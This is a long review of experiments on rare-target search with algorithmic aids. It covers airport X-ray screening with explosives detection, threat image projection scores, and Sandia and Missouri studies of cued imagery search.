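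In a 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested professional screeners with realistic color images. They analyzed results from 99 screeners in three groups, all with an aid that flagged 75% of bombs. In the first group, the aid's false alarms were all on harmless bags. In the second, they were all on bags that had a gun or a knife in a different spot from the one flagged. The third group had equal numbers of both kinds. The second and third groups detected knives at a rate about eight percentage points lower than the first. The effect on guns, which are larger and easier to recognize, was smaller and less consistent.

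The misplaced frames may not have caused all of this loss. The third group saw half as many miscues as the second, but it found no more knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a mixture of errors is harder to adapt to, because screeners who see only miscues can learn that a false alarm means something else is in the bag. With about 33 people in each group, differences between the groups could also have contributed.

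The researchers again favor sending every bag with an alarm to secondary search, where staff could find the knife by hand. For airports that leave the decision to the screener, CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends clear instructions to inspect the whole image after an alarm.

Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, co-authored every experiment described here that tested professional screeners. The results agree with each other, but they come from closely connected researchers and from simulated screening in which targets were more common than at a real checkpoint. Replication by other researchers, preferably using covert tests at working checkpoints, would strengthen the case for automated decision.

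### Why the main loss differs from mammography

The clearest harm from older CAD came from cancers the software left unmarked, but baggage screeners miss more explosives by overruling correct alarms. Of every 100 bombs inside bags in the 2022 experiment, screeners dismissed about 41 after a correct alarm and missed about 21 that triggered no alarm. They could not see well enough what the software had found, so they dismissed many correct alarms along with the false ones.

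Radiologists overrule correct marks too, as Cole's experiment showed. But a clinic could not have solved this by recalling every woman with a mark, because older CAD marked most healthy women. An airport can act on every alarm if the software flags few enough bags, because staff can resolve each one at the checkpoint with a trace test or a hand search. MASAI moved partway toward this with its instruction on recalling women in the top 1% of scores.

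### Better scanners and software for guns and knives

Computed tomography (CT) scanners build a three-dimensional image of the bag. Huegli and colleagues expect CT-based explosives detection to flag 80% or more of explosives and 5% or fewer of harmless bags. At exactly those rates, if 1.5% of bags contained explosives, only about one alarm in five would be correct, so screeners who judged the alarms would still have reason to doubt them. The main advantage of such a machine is that it flags few enough bags for an airport to search them all.

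Three-dimensional images may also help screeners see threats for themselves. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) describes an experiment on hold baggage in which screeners detected bombs better with 3D images than with 2D images of the same quality. A greater willingness to call a bag a threat did not fully explain the improvement. Inspecting a 3D image can take longer, but CASRA considers the system more efficient overall because it raises fewer false alarms.

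Airports are also beginning to use software that detects guns, knives and other prohibited items. The European Union (2023) amended its aviation security rules to cover this software, and the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) tests products against a common standard. In January, ECAC's (2026) updated list had one entry, SeeTrue's software for a CT scanner. In April, ECAC added software that Smiths Detection makes for its own scanner. The list gives each product's standard and configuration but no hit or false-alarm rates.

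According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and each country's aviation security authority must decide for itself. The trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today nevertheless called the April listing a certification in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026). The Netherlands had approved the Smiths algorithm 18 months before the listing (Bielby, 2024, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm*).

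There is still little evidence on how this software changes the way professionals search. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) announced an eye-tracking study of screeners with and without the software, but the center had not yet finished the analysis. In the closest published comparison, Chavaillaz and colleagues tested a simulated aid that made screeners more willing to report guns and knives but no better at recognizing them. Using the software alongside explosives detection would also add false alarms. If each system flagged 5% of harmless bags, up to 10% would need a search, twice the share that CASRA thinks airports can handle without more staff.

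Bielby reports that the Smiths product can also support "alarm-only" screening, in which a person looks only at images with an alarm. Nobody then checks for items the software misses. In the 2025 experiment, alarm-only screening would have reduced detection of complete bombs from at least 90% to at most 75%. For bombs hidden in electronics inside bags, it would have missed only about 5 more in every 100, because screeners rarely found the ones without an alarm. Trained screeners already find most guns, so an airport that stopped looking at unflagged bags would miss more guns unless the software had a very high hit rate for them.

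## What does inserting fictional threats into baggage images achieve?

A screener can work for years without seeing a real bomb in a bag. Threat image projection (TIP) supplies fictional ones, in five steps:

1. The software stores a library of prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats.
2. It selects a few of the bags passing through the machine, usually 1–4%, and merges a randomly chosen threat into each bag's image at a random position.
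3. The screener inspects the image like any other and presses a key if it seems to contain a threat.
4. After a key press, a message tells the screener whether the software had inserted a threat. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If it had not, staff search the bag. A message also appears after a miss.
5. The system records the hit or miss.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport where the software inserted threats into the images of 2.9% of cabin bags. The software used two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Each library held only about 250 different items, because each item appeared in four images taken from different angles.

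For hold baggage, the software can show a complete prepared image of a bag with a threat inside, because the screener never sees the bag itself. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) notes that airports also use prepared images for cabin bags when screeners work in a separate room.

Airports use threat image projection (TIP) to make threats less rare, to give screeners feedback and to measure how well each screener detects threats. TIP could serve some of these purposes better than others, so each needs its own evidence. Evans and colleagues used a similar method when they added old mammograms to a hospital's workload.

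### Do fictional threats help screeners find real ones?

Threat image projection raises threat prevalence from almost zero to a few percent. Laboratory volunteers still missed a much larger share of targets at that level than at 50% prevalence. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, inserted guns and knives each appeared in only about 0.4% of bags.

Making threats appear occasionally rather than almost never may matter more than raising their frequency from 2% to 50%. Players of *Airport Scanner* were far better at finding items that appeared more than 1% of the time than at finding the rarest ones, although practice may explain part of the difference.

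Experiments that improved the detection of rare targets inserted many more targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a remedy that Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested in 2007. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Ten bursts of 40 extra bags interrupted this work. Half of the bags in each burst contained a target, and the volunteers got feedback on their answers. They missed no larger a share of targets in the low-prevalence bags than in the bursts. False alarms also rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly made people more willing to report a threat. Later studies of airport officers and of cytologists, who look for cancerous cells, found some gain in d′ too. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so an airport would have to repeat the bursts throughout a shift.

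Inserted targets also have to resemble the real ones to help people find them. In the 2007 study, putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Becker and colleagues had students search for both a T and an O, and varied how often each letter appeared in the extra trials. Students got better at detecting a letter when the extra trials contained it more often. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials steered people towards objects resembling the frequently inserted letter, without making them inspect more objects overall. TIP may therefore help screeners find threats like those in its library but do little to help them find other kinds.

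Chen and Howe tested inserted targets as a substitute for a second reader. In one arrangement, two people independently searched each image for a target that appeared 4% of the time. In the other, one person searched each image plus extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence to 44% while keeping the total workload the same. With the extra targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in d′. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. But one person with inserted targets did about as well as two people without them. The experiment does not show how one person would have done without the extra targets, and it involved only 14 initial observers, who were not radiologists.

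Targets, including the inserted ones, appeared in roughly 16% to 44% of the images in the burst experiment, Becker's first experiment and Chen and Howe's. With TIP, targets appear in a far smaller share of images.

Professional screeners also respond to prevalence. Buser's *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023) includes a 2020 experiment in which 71 screeners searched bags for an hour each at 12.5% and 50% prevalence. As with TIP, they got feedback on images that contained a threat. They found more threats at 50% but also stopped more harmless bags. The difference in false alarms grew after the first 20 minutes and then held steady, although the screeners had known the prevalence from the start. They seem to have responded more to how often they saw threats than to knowing the prevalence, which is a reason to insert threats instead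 of only warning screeners about them.

Oddly, d′ was higher at 12.5% prevalence, where the screeners also worked faster. Buser argues that d′ is misleading here because it assumes that the evidence varies equally for bags with and without a threat. An alternative measure drops that assumption:

d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the standard deviation for harmless bags divided by the standard deviation for bags with a threat. If s is 1, the formula gives d′. The researchers estimated an s of 0.65 from the screeners' results, and with that value the difference between the two prevalences disappeared. That was bound to happen, because their estimate assumed that prevalence changed only the criterion. Earlier baggage studies, including one that used confidence ratings, are stronger evidence for their interpretation because they also found values of about 0.6.

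A direct test of TIP would compare the results of covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, when TIP is switched on and when it is off. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study used TIP throughout, so its covert tests cannot provide that comparison. The laboratory work makes it plausible that TIP helps, mainly by making screeners more willing to stop bags, but it does not estimate the benefit at 3% prevalence.

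### What the feedback teaches

Feedback that mostly confirms "absent" answers strengthens the prevalence effect. Threat image projection (TIP) largely avoids this because screeners get no message when they correctly clear a bag. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when people get feedback only during bursts of frequent targets, they judge the overall prevalence from those bursts. TIP messages may similarly make threats seem more common.

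The message after an alarm on an ordinary bag is riskier. It means only that the software did not insert a threat, but Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who has seen only fictional bombs may take it to mean that the bag is safe. A mandatory search of the bag guards against this mistake. The researchers also recommend frequent covert tests, so that screeners expect some threats to be real.

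### How many inserted threats does a score need?

Airports use TIP scores to decide who needs more training, and some also use them to reward or penalize screeners. These uses require reliable scores, meaning that differences in scores reflect lasting differences between screeners rather than luck. Researchers estimate reliability by splitting each screener's results in two and correlating the halves across screeners. The correlation would be 1 if luck had no effect on the scores and 0 if the scores differed only by luck.

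Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared two kinds of TIP:

| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| TIP images | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 |
| Correlation between odd and even days, one month of data | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Same, all data | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |
| Correlation between consecutive periods | 0.32–0.58 | 0.60–0.75 |

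The cabin scores were too unreliable for judging individual screeners. Nearly all the cabin screeners found nearly all the inserted threats, so their scores differed little. Random insertion also gave some screeners harder images than others. The hold-baggage library was more difficult, and it always showed each threat in the same place in the same bag.

Buser and colleagues had far more cabin data, with 1.2 million insertions seen by 728 screeners over four years. They found that reliability rose with the number of insertions as a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

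kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On average, 125 insertions gave a reliability of 0.7. Raising that to 0.8 takes 1.7 times as many.

| Reliability | Insertions needed, average | Range over eight half-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 93–189 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 159–324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357–728 |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener. The average screener saw 345 insertions in half a year. The share of screeners who saw too few for a reliability of 0.8 rose from a quarter in the first half-year to 82% in the last. The average hit rate rose over the four years, which brought the screeners' scores closer together, so it took more insertions to tell them apart.

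A detection rate measured over 100 insertions is still imprecise. A screener who finds 88% of inserted threats in the long run will usually score between about 82% and 94% by chance alone.

Pooling data from many screeners reduces this noise and makes TIP useful for research. Buser summarizes a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez, who analyzed four months of TIP data from an Australian airport. Over sessions of up to 30 minutes, the hit rate fell by about two percentage points, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. Without a false-alarm rate, the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become less able to see threats or less willing to report them.

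In Buser's own four-month field study, some screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. When the workload was high, their hit rate again fell as the session went on. They also stopped fewer bags and decided faster, which suggests a stricter criterion. In the 2020 experiment, detection showed no decline over a full hour, whether or not screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Those without breaks reported more distress, which a TIP score would not have revealed.

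### Does a high score predict the detection of real threats?

Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff's team that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert-test results in one data set and none in another. They then analyzed 1,184 covert tests at their own airport, where screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of passing a covert test were 1.46 times as high for screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher. If a screener with an average TIP hit rate passes 79% of covert tests, one a standard deviation higher would pass about 85% and one a standard deviation lower about 72%.

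The score is therefore informative about how well screeners detect real threats, but the difficulty of a covert test had a much larger effect on whether they passed it. The odds of passing the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds of passing the easiest. Screeners also found a smaller share of covert test items than of TIP threats, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

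The correlation may also partly reflect how readily screeners stop a bag. If two screeners both have a d′ of 2.5, but one stops 5% of harmless bags and the other 15%, they would find 80% and 93% of threats respectively. The second would score higher on both TIP and covert tests without being any better at recognizing threats. Such differences are realistic, since the rate of alarms on bags with no inserted threat ranged from 0% to 19% in Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin data. Some of those alarms were for real prohibited items, however, so this is not a true false-alarm rate. Buser and colleagues likewise lacked a usable false-alarm rate, partly because screeners reject many bags for oversized liquids or electronics left inside.

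### Which inserted threats look wrong?

Screeners have said that they recognize some inserted threats because the images look artificial. To find out how common such images are, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their airport. After correction for the deliberate oversampling of missed threats, the results were:

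| Problem | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe | 17% |
| Threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it | 15% |
| Either of these | 24% |
| Threat was somewhere no attacker would put it | 26% |
| Any of these | 34% |

Most of these problems occurred in trays of loose items, where 65% of the inserted threats had at least one, compared with 8% in bags. For example, a gun lying on top of a small purse may look genuine, but no attacker would expect to get it through screening.

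Every image contained an inserted threat, and the screeners could display a red frame around it, so these ratings do not measure how often screeners can tell an inserted threat from a real one. Screeners who notice an odd angle when asked about it also may not use it to find the threat.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested whether these flaws make threats easier to find. Another 83 screeners searched the same images, mixed with images that had no threat. They found threats more often when the angle was odd, by an estimated 6.5 percentage points, but not when the threat seemed to pass through other objects, perhaps because a screener notices that flaw only after finding the threat. Since odd angles affected about one image in six, removing them would raise the airport's miss rate only from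 11.7% to 12.8%.

Images with little clutter inflate the detection rate far more. When the researchers excluded them, the rate was about 10 points lower. An airport could make TIP more realistic by inserting more threats into images of packed bags, although screeners would still need some in simple images to stay attentive to those.

### A threat that the library lacks

A TIP score is an average of hit rates for different kinds of threat, weighted by how often the software inserts each. Any kind missing from the library therefore has no effect on the score. The example below uses invented hit rates for a library with roughly the mix at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but with no bare explosives.

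| | Share of insertions | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bombs | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Guns | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| Knives | 15% | 80% | 80% |
| Other | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Bare explosives | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| **TIP score** | | **89%** | **89%** |

Both screeners score 89%, but A would miss four out of five bare explosives. A screener with that score could detect anywhere from 0% to 100% of bare explosives. Detection can vary widely between kinds of threat in practice. In Huegli's 2020 experiment, screeners found most complete bombs but overruled about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives.

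Adding the missing threat to the library would not be enough if the airport looked only at overall scores. If bare explosives made up 5% of insertions, A would score 85% and B 88%. With 345 insertions, chance alone can move a score by more than three percentage points. Counting bare explosives separately would be more informative, because A would find three or four of the about 17 inserted in half a year, and B would find about 12.

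### What happens beside an automated detector?

The machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosives detection. When a machine has it, the meaning of a TIP score depends on whether the system also marks inserted bombs. A detector that analyzes the original scan cannot detect a bomb that the software adds to the image later. To mark it, the system would have to run detection on the merged data or add a mark artificially.

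Huegli's 2022 experiment with bombs hidden in electronics inside packed bags shows how much this could matter. The aid flagged 75% of the bombs. Screeners acted on 46% of those alarms and found 18% of the bombs without one. If inserted bombs were equally hard to find, the results would be:

| | Bombs found |
|---|---|
| TIP score, detector marks no inserted bombs | 18% |
| TIP score, detector marks 75% of them | 39% |
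| Real bombs, screener judges each alarm | 39% |
| Real bombs, every alarm leads to a search | 80% |

The 18% comes from only four bombs, so these figures are only an illustration.

If inserted bombs are not marked, a screener's score on them would greatly understate how many real bombs the checkpoint finds. The score could still be the right measure for an airport that searches every bag with an alarm, because screeners there contribute by finding what the detector misses. But the inserted bombs would have to be as hard to see as those the detector misses, and bombs chosen at random from a library would probably be easier. Screeners might also learn that an obvious bomb without a mark is usually fictional.

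If the detector marks inserted bombs, a screener's score reflects both the ability to recognize a bomb and the willingness to accept an alarm. A screener could then score well by accepting the detector's alarms and still find few unmarked bombs. Recording results separately for marked and unmarked inserted bombs would solve this problem.

### How far should airports rely on TIP?

The best argument for TIP is that nothing else provides as much evidence about individual screeners. In Buser and colleagues' analysis of covert tests, the average screener had taken 2.5 tests in four years, too few to judge anyone, but had seen 1,072 inserted threats. TIP also tests screeners during ordinary work, when they do not know which bag contains a threat, and gives them regular practice with weapons they would otherwise hardly ever see. Because a missed bomb could kill many people, even a small improvement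 in detection could justify TIP.

The best argument against relying on these scores is that screeners can raise them without getting better at finding real threats, either by stopping more bags or by learning the image library. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but a screener who worked there for all four years would have seen about 2,800 insertions, drawn from only about 500 items at any one time. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in hit rates came from better detection and how much from familiarity. They recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, which would make the test more informative but scores from different years hard to compare.

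Schwaninger is an author of most of these studies too, and CASRA, which he chairs, sells software for analyzing TIP data and has its own TIP libraries. But the studies also report unfavorable results, including the low reliability of cabin baggage scores in 2005.

Testing screeners with prepared images of both harmless and dangerous bags would remove one of the main weaknesses of inserting threats, the lack of a real false-alarm rate. Hold-baggage systems can show both kinds of image, so they can distinguish a skilled screener from one who simply stops more bags. Cabin screeners in a separate room could take the same kind of test, but those at the belt would notice that the bag on the screen was not the one in front of them.

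## What do experiments with aided search of imagery show?

An analyst searching aerial or satellite images has to examine a much larger area than someone checking a bag, and may overlook something important that nobody asked them to find. Military researchers were testing aids for this kind of search by the late 1990s. They usually called the aid's marks "cues".

### When a correct mark hides something worse

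In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and look for targets camouflaged in the terrain. Cues pointed out some of the targets and were correct either 100% or 75% of the time. With cues, people got better at finding expected targets but worse at noticing unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable.

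In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), the unexpected target was a nuclear device, which was more important than the soldiers and tanks participants were mainly looking for, and which they were supposed to report first. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) found that people noticed an unexpected target near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable.

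In the airport experiment with misplaced frames, screeners overlooked knives after the software marked something harmless. In this experiment, people overlooked a target even when the cue beside it correctly marked another target, perhaps because they stopped searching once they had something to report. An aid's hit rate would not include these misses, because it covers only the targets the aid is supposed to mark. Less reliable cues are a poor remedy because they also help less with the expected targets.

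In *New alternative methods of analyzing human behavior in cued target acquisition* (2003), Maltz and Shinar varied the difficulty of the search and the reliability of the cues. People relied on cues more when the search was difficult and when they thought the cues were reliable. Cues generally helped in difficult searches but made performance worse in easy ones, so Maltz and Shinar advised using them only where the search is hard enough to justify the intrusion.

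*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of the terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might make mistakes restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

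### Missile sites in China

In these experiments, the aid marked targets in a scene that the person was also searching. When the area is large, software can instead search all of it first and show people only the places it flags as suspicious. Marcum, Davis and colleagues tested this at the University of Missouri in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), using commercial satellite images of southeastern China. The images had a resolution of one meter, according to SpaceNews.

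The software examined about 19.6 million small image tiles and flagged some 9,300 of them. A second program grouped neighboring detections into a ranked list of about 2,100 candidate sites, which covered 0.15% of the land area. Four people with no imagery analysis experience then reviewed the candidates, taking 42 minutes on average. That was about 81 times faster than a conventional visual search of the same 88,640 square kilometers, which by that ratio would take about 57 hours. If they looked at the whole list, they spent little more than a second on each candidate.

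The software saved a great deal of time, but it did not help people find more sites. Marcum's team reports nearly the same accuracy for both methods, an F1 score of about 90%. This score combines hits, misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The F1 score penalizes a missed site and a false alarm equally. According to a follow-up study, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020), the search area contains only 16 missile sites. An analyst who found all 16 and raised four false alarms would score 89%, while one who found 13 and raised no false alarms would score 90%. The first result is far better for someone who has to know about every site.

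The 16 sites made up about 0.8% of the 2,100 candidates, a prevalence similar to that in breast screening, so the Missouri study is a small test of rare-target search. Sorting helped because reviewers had one site for every 130 candidates to check, instead of one for every 5,500 square kilometers to search. But a reviewer who sees only the candidates cannot find a site the software missed, just as nobody would catch an unflagged gun under alarm-only baggage screening. The method also requires examples to train the software. Missile sites have a recognizable layout, and the researchers had collected images of them from around the world.

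### An aid that is right half the time

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has run the field's most detailed experiments on how people respond to an aid's mistakes. Its researchers were interested in nuclear safeguards, the monitoring and inspections that check that countries are not diverting nuclear material or building secret facilities. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues) summarizes the results for safeguards specialists. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) gives the full data for five of the experiments.

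Participants looked for a T with a centered crossbar among similar shapes with an off-center crossbar, which the researchers called Ls. Each image had ten letters on a cloudy gray background. Each person saw 120 images, 72 of which contained a T. In the first experiment people had no aid. In the others, a blue box supposedly marked where an algorithm had found a T. The researchers actually placed the boxes themselves to control the number and type of errors. They told participants that the boxes were not always right, and gave no feedback on the answers.

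The aid could err by boxing an L in an image without a T, leaving a T unboxed, or boxing an L when there was a T elsewhere in the image. In the second experiment, these errors were equally common, and the aid was right on 50% to 95% of images, depending on the group.

People without an aid were right on 79% of images according to Gastelum and colleagues' summary, and 80% according to the full data. People with an aid did better, even when the aid was right only half the time. The table compares their scores with the score a person would get by answering "present" whenever there was a box and "absent" otherwise. That score is calculated from the makeup of the images.

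| Accuracy of the aid | Following every box blindly | Experienced online workers | Ordinary online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | | | 80% |
| 50% | 67% | 87% | |
| 60% | 73% | 88% | |
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 80–86% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 86–89% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 91–94% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | |

Blindly following the aid gives more correct answers than you would expect from its accuracy, because a box on the wrong letter still leads to the right answer if the image contains a T.

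The gain from 80% to 87% with the aid that was right half the time is less certain than it looks, because the two groups came from different pools of workers. Nearly all participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. After many people in the first experiment clicked at random, the researchers restricted the second to workers with a "master" qualification, which Amazon gives for consistently good work. The last three experiments again used ordinary workers, and two of these reused image sets from the second. No experiment tested ordinary workers with the 50% aid. With an aid that was right 70% of the time, they scored 80–86%, depending on their instructions, which was zero to six points above the unaided group.

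An earlier Sandia experiment gives better support for the claim that a poor aid can help, because it tested people both with and without an aid. In slides on the results, Gastelum (2020) reports that people found 74% of the targets without an aid and more than 90% when the aid marked the target. They also found targets faster, in less than 2.9 seconds instead of 4.3. When the aid left the target unmarked, they found 75%, about the same as without help. They did slightly worse when it marked a wrong letter in an image that contained a target.

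A poor aid can help in this task because checking a box takes only a glance. If the boxed letter is a T, the search is over. Otherwise, the person has lost little time and can search as before. The benefit depends on people continuing to search when the boxed letter is not a T.

### Targets without a box

In the later experiments, many people stopped searching or searched carelessly. Without an aid, participants found 74% of the Ts. When the aid left a T unboxed and marked nothing else, ordinary workers found between 19% and 51%, depending on the aid and the instructions, and less than half in most groups. This fits Drew's eye-tracking finding that people given marks looked at less of the display.

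Some of this difference probably arose because the researchers excluded anyone who was right on less than 60% of the images. In the unaided experiment, this removed most of the people who clicked at random, and the researchers excluded 21 of 58 participants in all. But someone who followed the boxes without searching would score at least 70% with the 70% aid, whatever kinds of error the aid made, and would stay in the data. In the three later experiments, the researchers excluded only about 13% of participants. The aided groups may therefore include more people who were not trying.

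The experienced workers found 66% of the unmarked targets with the 70% aid, 67% with the 80% aid and 52% with the 90% aid. All three figures are below the 74% that ordinary workers found without an aid, so lack of effort by ordinary workers cannot explain the whole effect.

Even so, people with an aid found more targets overall whenever it marked most of them. Matzen and colleagues suggest that an aid that finds only half of the targets can still be useful, but that depends on how many of the unmarked targets people find themselves. Suppose an aid marks half of all targets and people accept 99% of its correct marks. If they also find 65% of the unmarked targets, as the experienced workers did with the 70% and 80% aids, they would find 82% of all targets, up from 74%. If they find only 35% of the unmarked targets, which is typical of the ordinary workers, they would find 67% of all targets,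 fewer than they would without the aid.

### Do better aids make people less careful?

Gastelum and colleagues tell safeguards specialists that people notice fewer of an aid's errors as the aid improves. Their full data support this claim less consistently than their summary suggests. The figures below are for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, in that order.

| Participants | Errors the aid made | False marks rejected | Unmarked targets found |
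|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers | All three kinds | 94%, 97%, 89% | 66%, 67%, 52% |
| Ordinary workers | Only false marks | 78%, 74%, 64% | |
| Ordinary workers | Only unmarked targets | | 48%, 43%, 37% |
| Ordinary workers, told to classify every image correctly | All three kinds | 41%, 33%, 55% | 28%, 20%, 30% |

Experienced workers were significantly worse at rejecting false marks from the 95% aid than from the 50% aid. Ordinary workers whose aid made only one kind of error showed the expected decline, but it was not statistically significant. In the last two experiments, people were no worse at rejecting false marks when the aid was better, and they rejected some of them more often. Each participant also saw few errors by the best aids. The 90% aid in the second experiment made four errors of each kind and the 95% aid made two, so one careless answer could change a person's rate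 by 25 or 50 percentage points.

The mix of the aid's errors also affected people's performance. When the aid was right 90% of the time, people were best at rejecting false marks if most of its errors were false marks (89% rejected) and worst if most were unmarked targets (50%). Frequent false marks may remind people that the aid is fallible, because people are most likely to notice that kind of error. When most errors were unmarked targets, people found 46% of those targets with an aid that was right 70% of the time, but significantly fewer (26%) with the 90% aid.

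Where people did miss more targets with a better aid, the cause may have been the rarity of targets in the images without a box, rather than trust in the aid. An aid that misses fewer targets leaves fewer of them in those images. In the second experiment, 42% of the images without a box contained a T when the aid was right half the time, 17% when it was right 80% of the time and 8% when it was right 90% of the time. People usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer (the prevalence effect), so they should miss a larger share of the unmarked targets as the aid improves, whatever they think of it. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need another group to search the same unboxed images with no aid.

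Among people who used the half-right aid, those who overestimated its accuracy gave the right answer on 67% of the images where it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Overestimating the aid may have made people careless, but careless people would also notice fewer of its errors and so overestimate it.

### Which instructions helped

Two of the experiments, with about 300 people each, used different instructions to try to make people more alert. The table gives the share of unmarked targets that people found.

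| Instruction | 70% aid | 80% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify all images correctly | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a target matter most | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Images without a target matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Watch for any error by the aid | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Watch for targets the aid has missed | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Watch for false marks | 19% | 31% | 38% |

A warning about missed targets had no significant effect on finding them. A general warning about errors helped somewhat, compared with only telling people to classify everything correctly. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on images without a target. It seems to have led people to search the images without a box more carefully, since they spent longer on those where they missed the target. Even the best of these groups found a smaller share of the unmarked targets than people with no aid.

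Matzen and colleagues at Sandia acknowledge that these participants, who earned $2, had little reason to try hard. A professional who expects serious consequences from a miss may respond more strongly to a warning. The researchers suggest paying people for each error they catch, or testing professionals on their own work.

### Cooling towers, novices and experts

Many real targets are harder to recognize than a T, even when a person looks straight at them. The Sandia researchers therefore also asked people to search photographs of real structures for hyperboloid cooling towers, the wide, curved towers at many power stations. Other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam. The simulated aid was right 80% of the time.

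Compared with working unaided, the online participants, whom the researchers treated as novices, did better when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong. False marks misled them, although such marks had done little harm in the letter task except with the most accurate aids. Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021) report in *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* that the aid lowered overall accuracy on photographs without a cooling tower. A novice may not know whether a boxed smokestack counts as a cooling tower and may accept the mark. The inexperienced readers who accepted false marks on brain scans seem to have had the same difficulty.

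One apparent exception probably reflects how the researchers scored answers. In Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues' *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2021), a box on the wrong object did less harm than expected when the photograph also contained a real tower. Participants only had to say whether there was a tower, so a novice who accepted the wrong box would still have answered correctly. In real inspection work, the same mistake could send an inspector to the wrong building.

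The researchers also tested a small number of Sandia's own experts on the nuclear fuel cycle. Correct output helped them, and wrong output left them about as accurate as without an aid. They did better even when the aid correctly left a photograph unmarked, which suggests they took the absence of a box as evidence. According to Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues' final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the most difficult images.

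The expert result is encouraging but weak. Gastelum and colleagues call it a small case study, and a moderate loss could easily go undetected with so few participants. Cooling towers are also familiar to anyone who works on the nuclear fuel cycle, and Gastelum and colleagues expect that a safeguards analyst judging unfamiliar equipment may behave more like a novice. The airport evidence supports this, because experienced screeners recognized complete bombs on their own but dismissed many correct alarms on bare explosives.

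*The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) concludes from the differences between the two tasks that an aid needs testing on the work it is meant for, especially when the target is ill-defined. Experiments that measure what working imagery analysts detect and miss with a real AI system are still hard to find.

### Were any of the targets rare?

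The Sandia experiments with an aid are informative about responses to an algorithm's errors, but they did not test rare-target search. The studies differ enormously in prevalence:

| Study | Algorithmic aid | Share of cases with a target |
|---|---|---|
| Marcum and colleagues, missile sites | List of candidates | About 0.8% |
| Matzen and colleagues, letters | Simulated boxes | 60% (two-thirds in one experiment) |
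| Sandia, unaided letter search | None | 50%, 10%, 1% or 0.1% |

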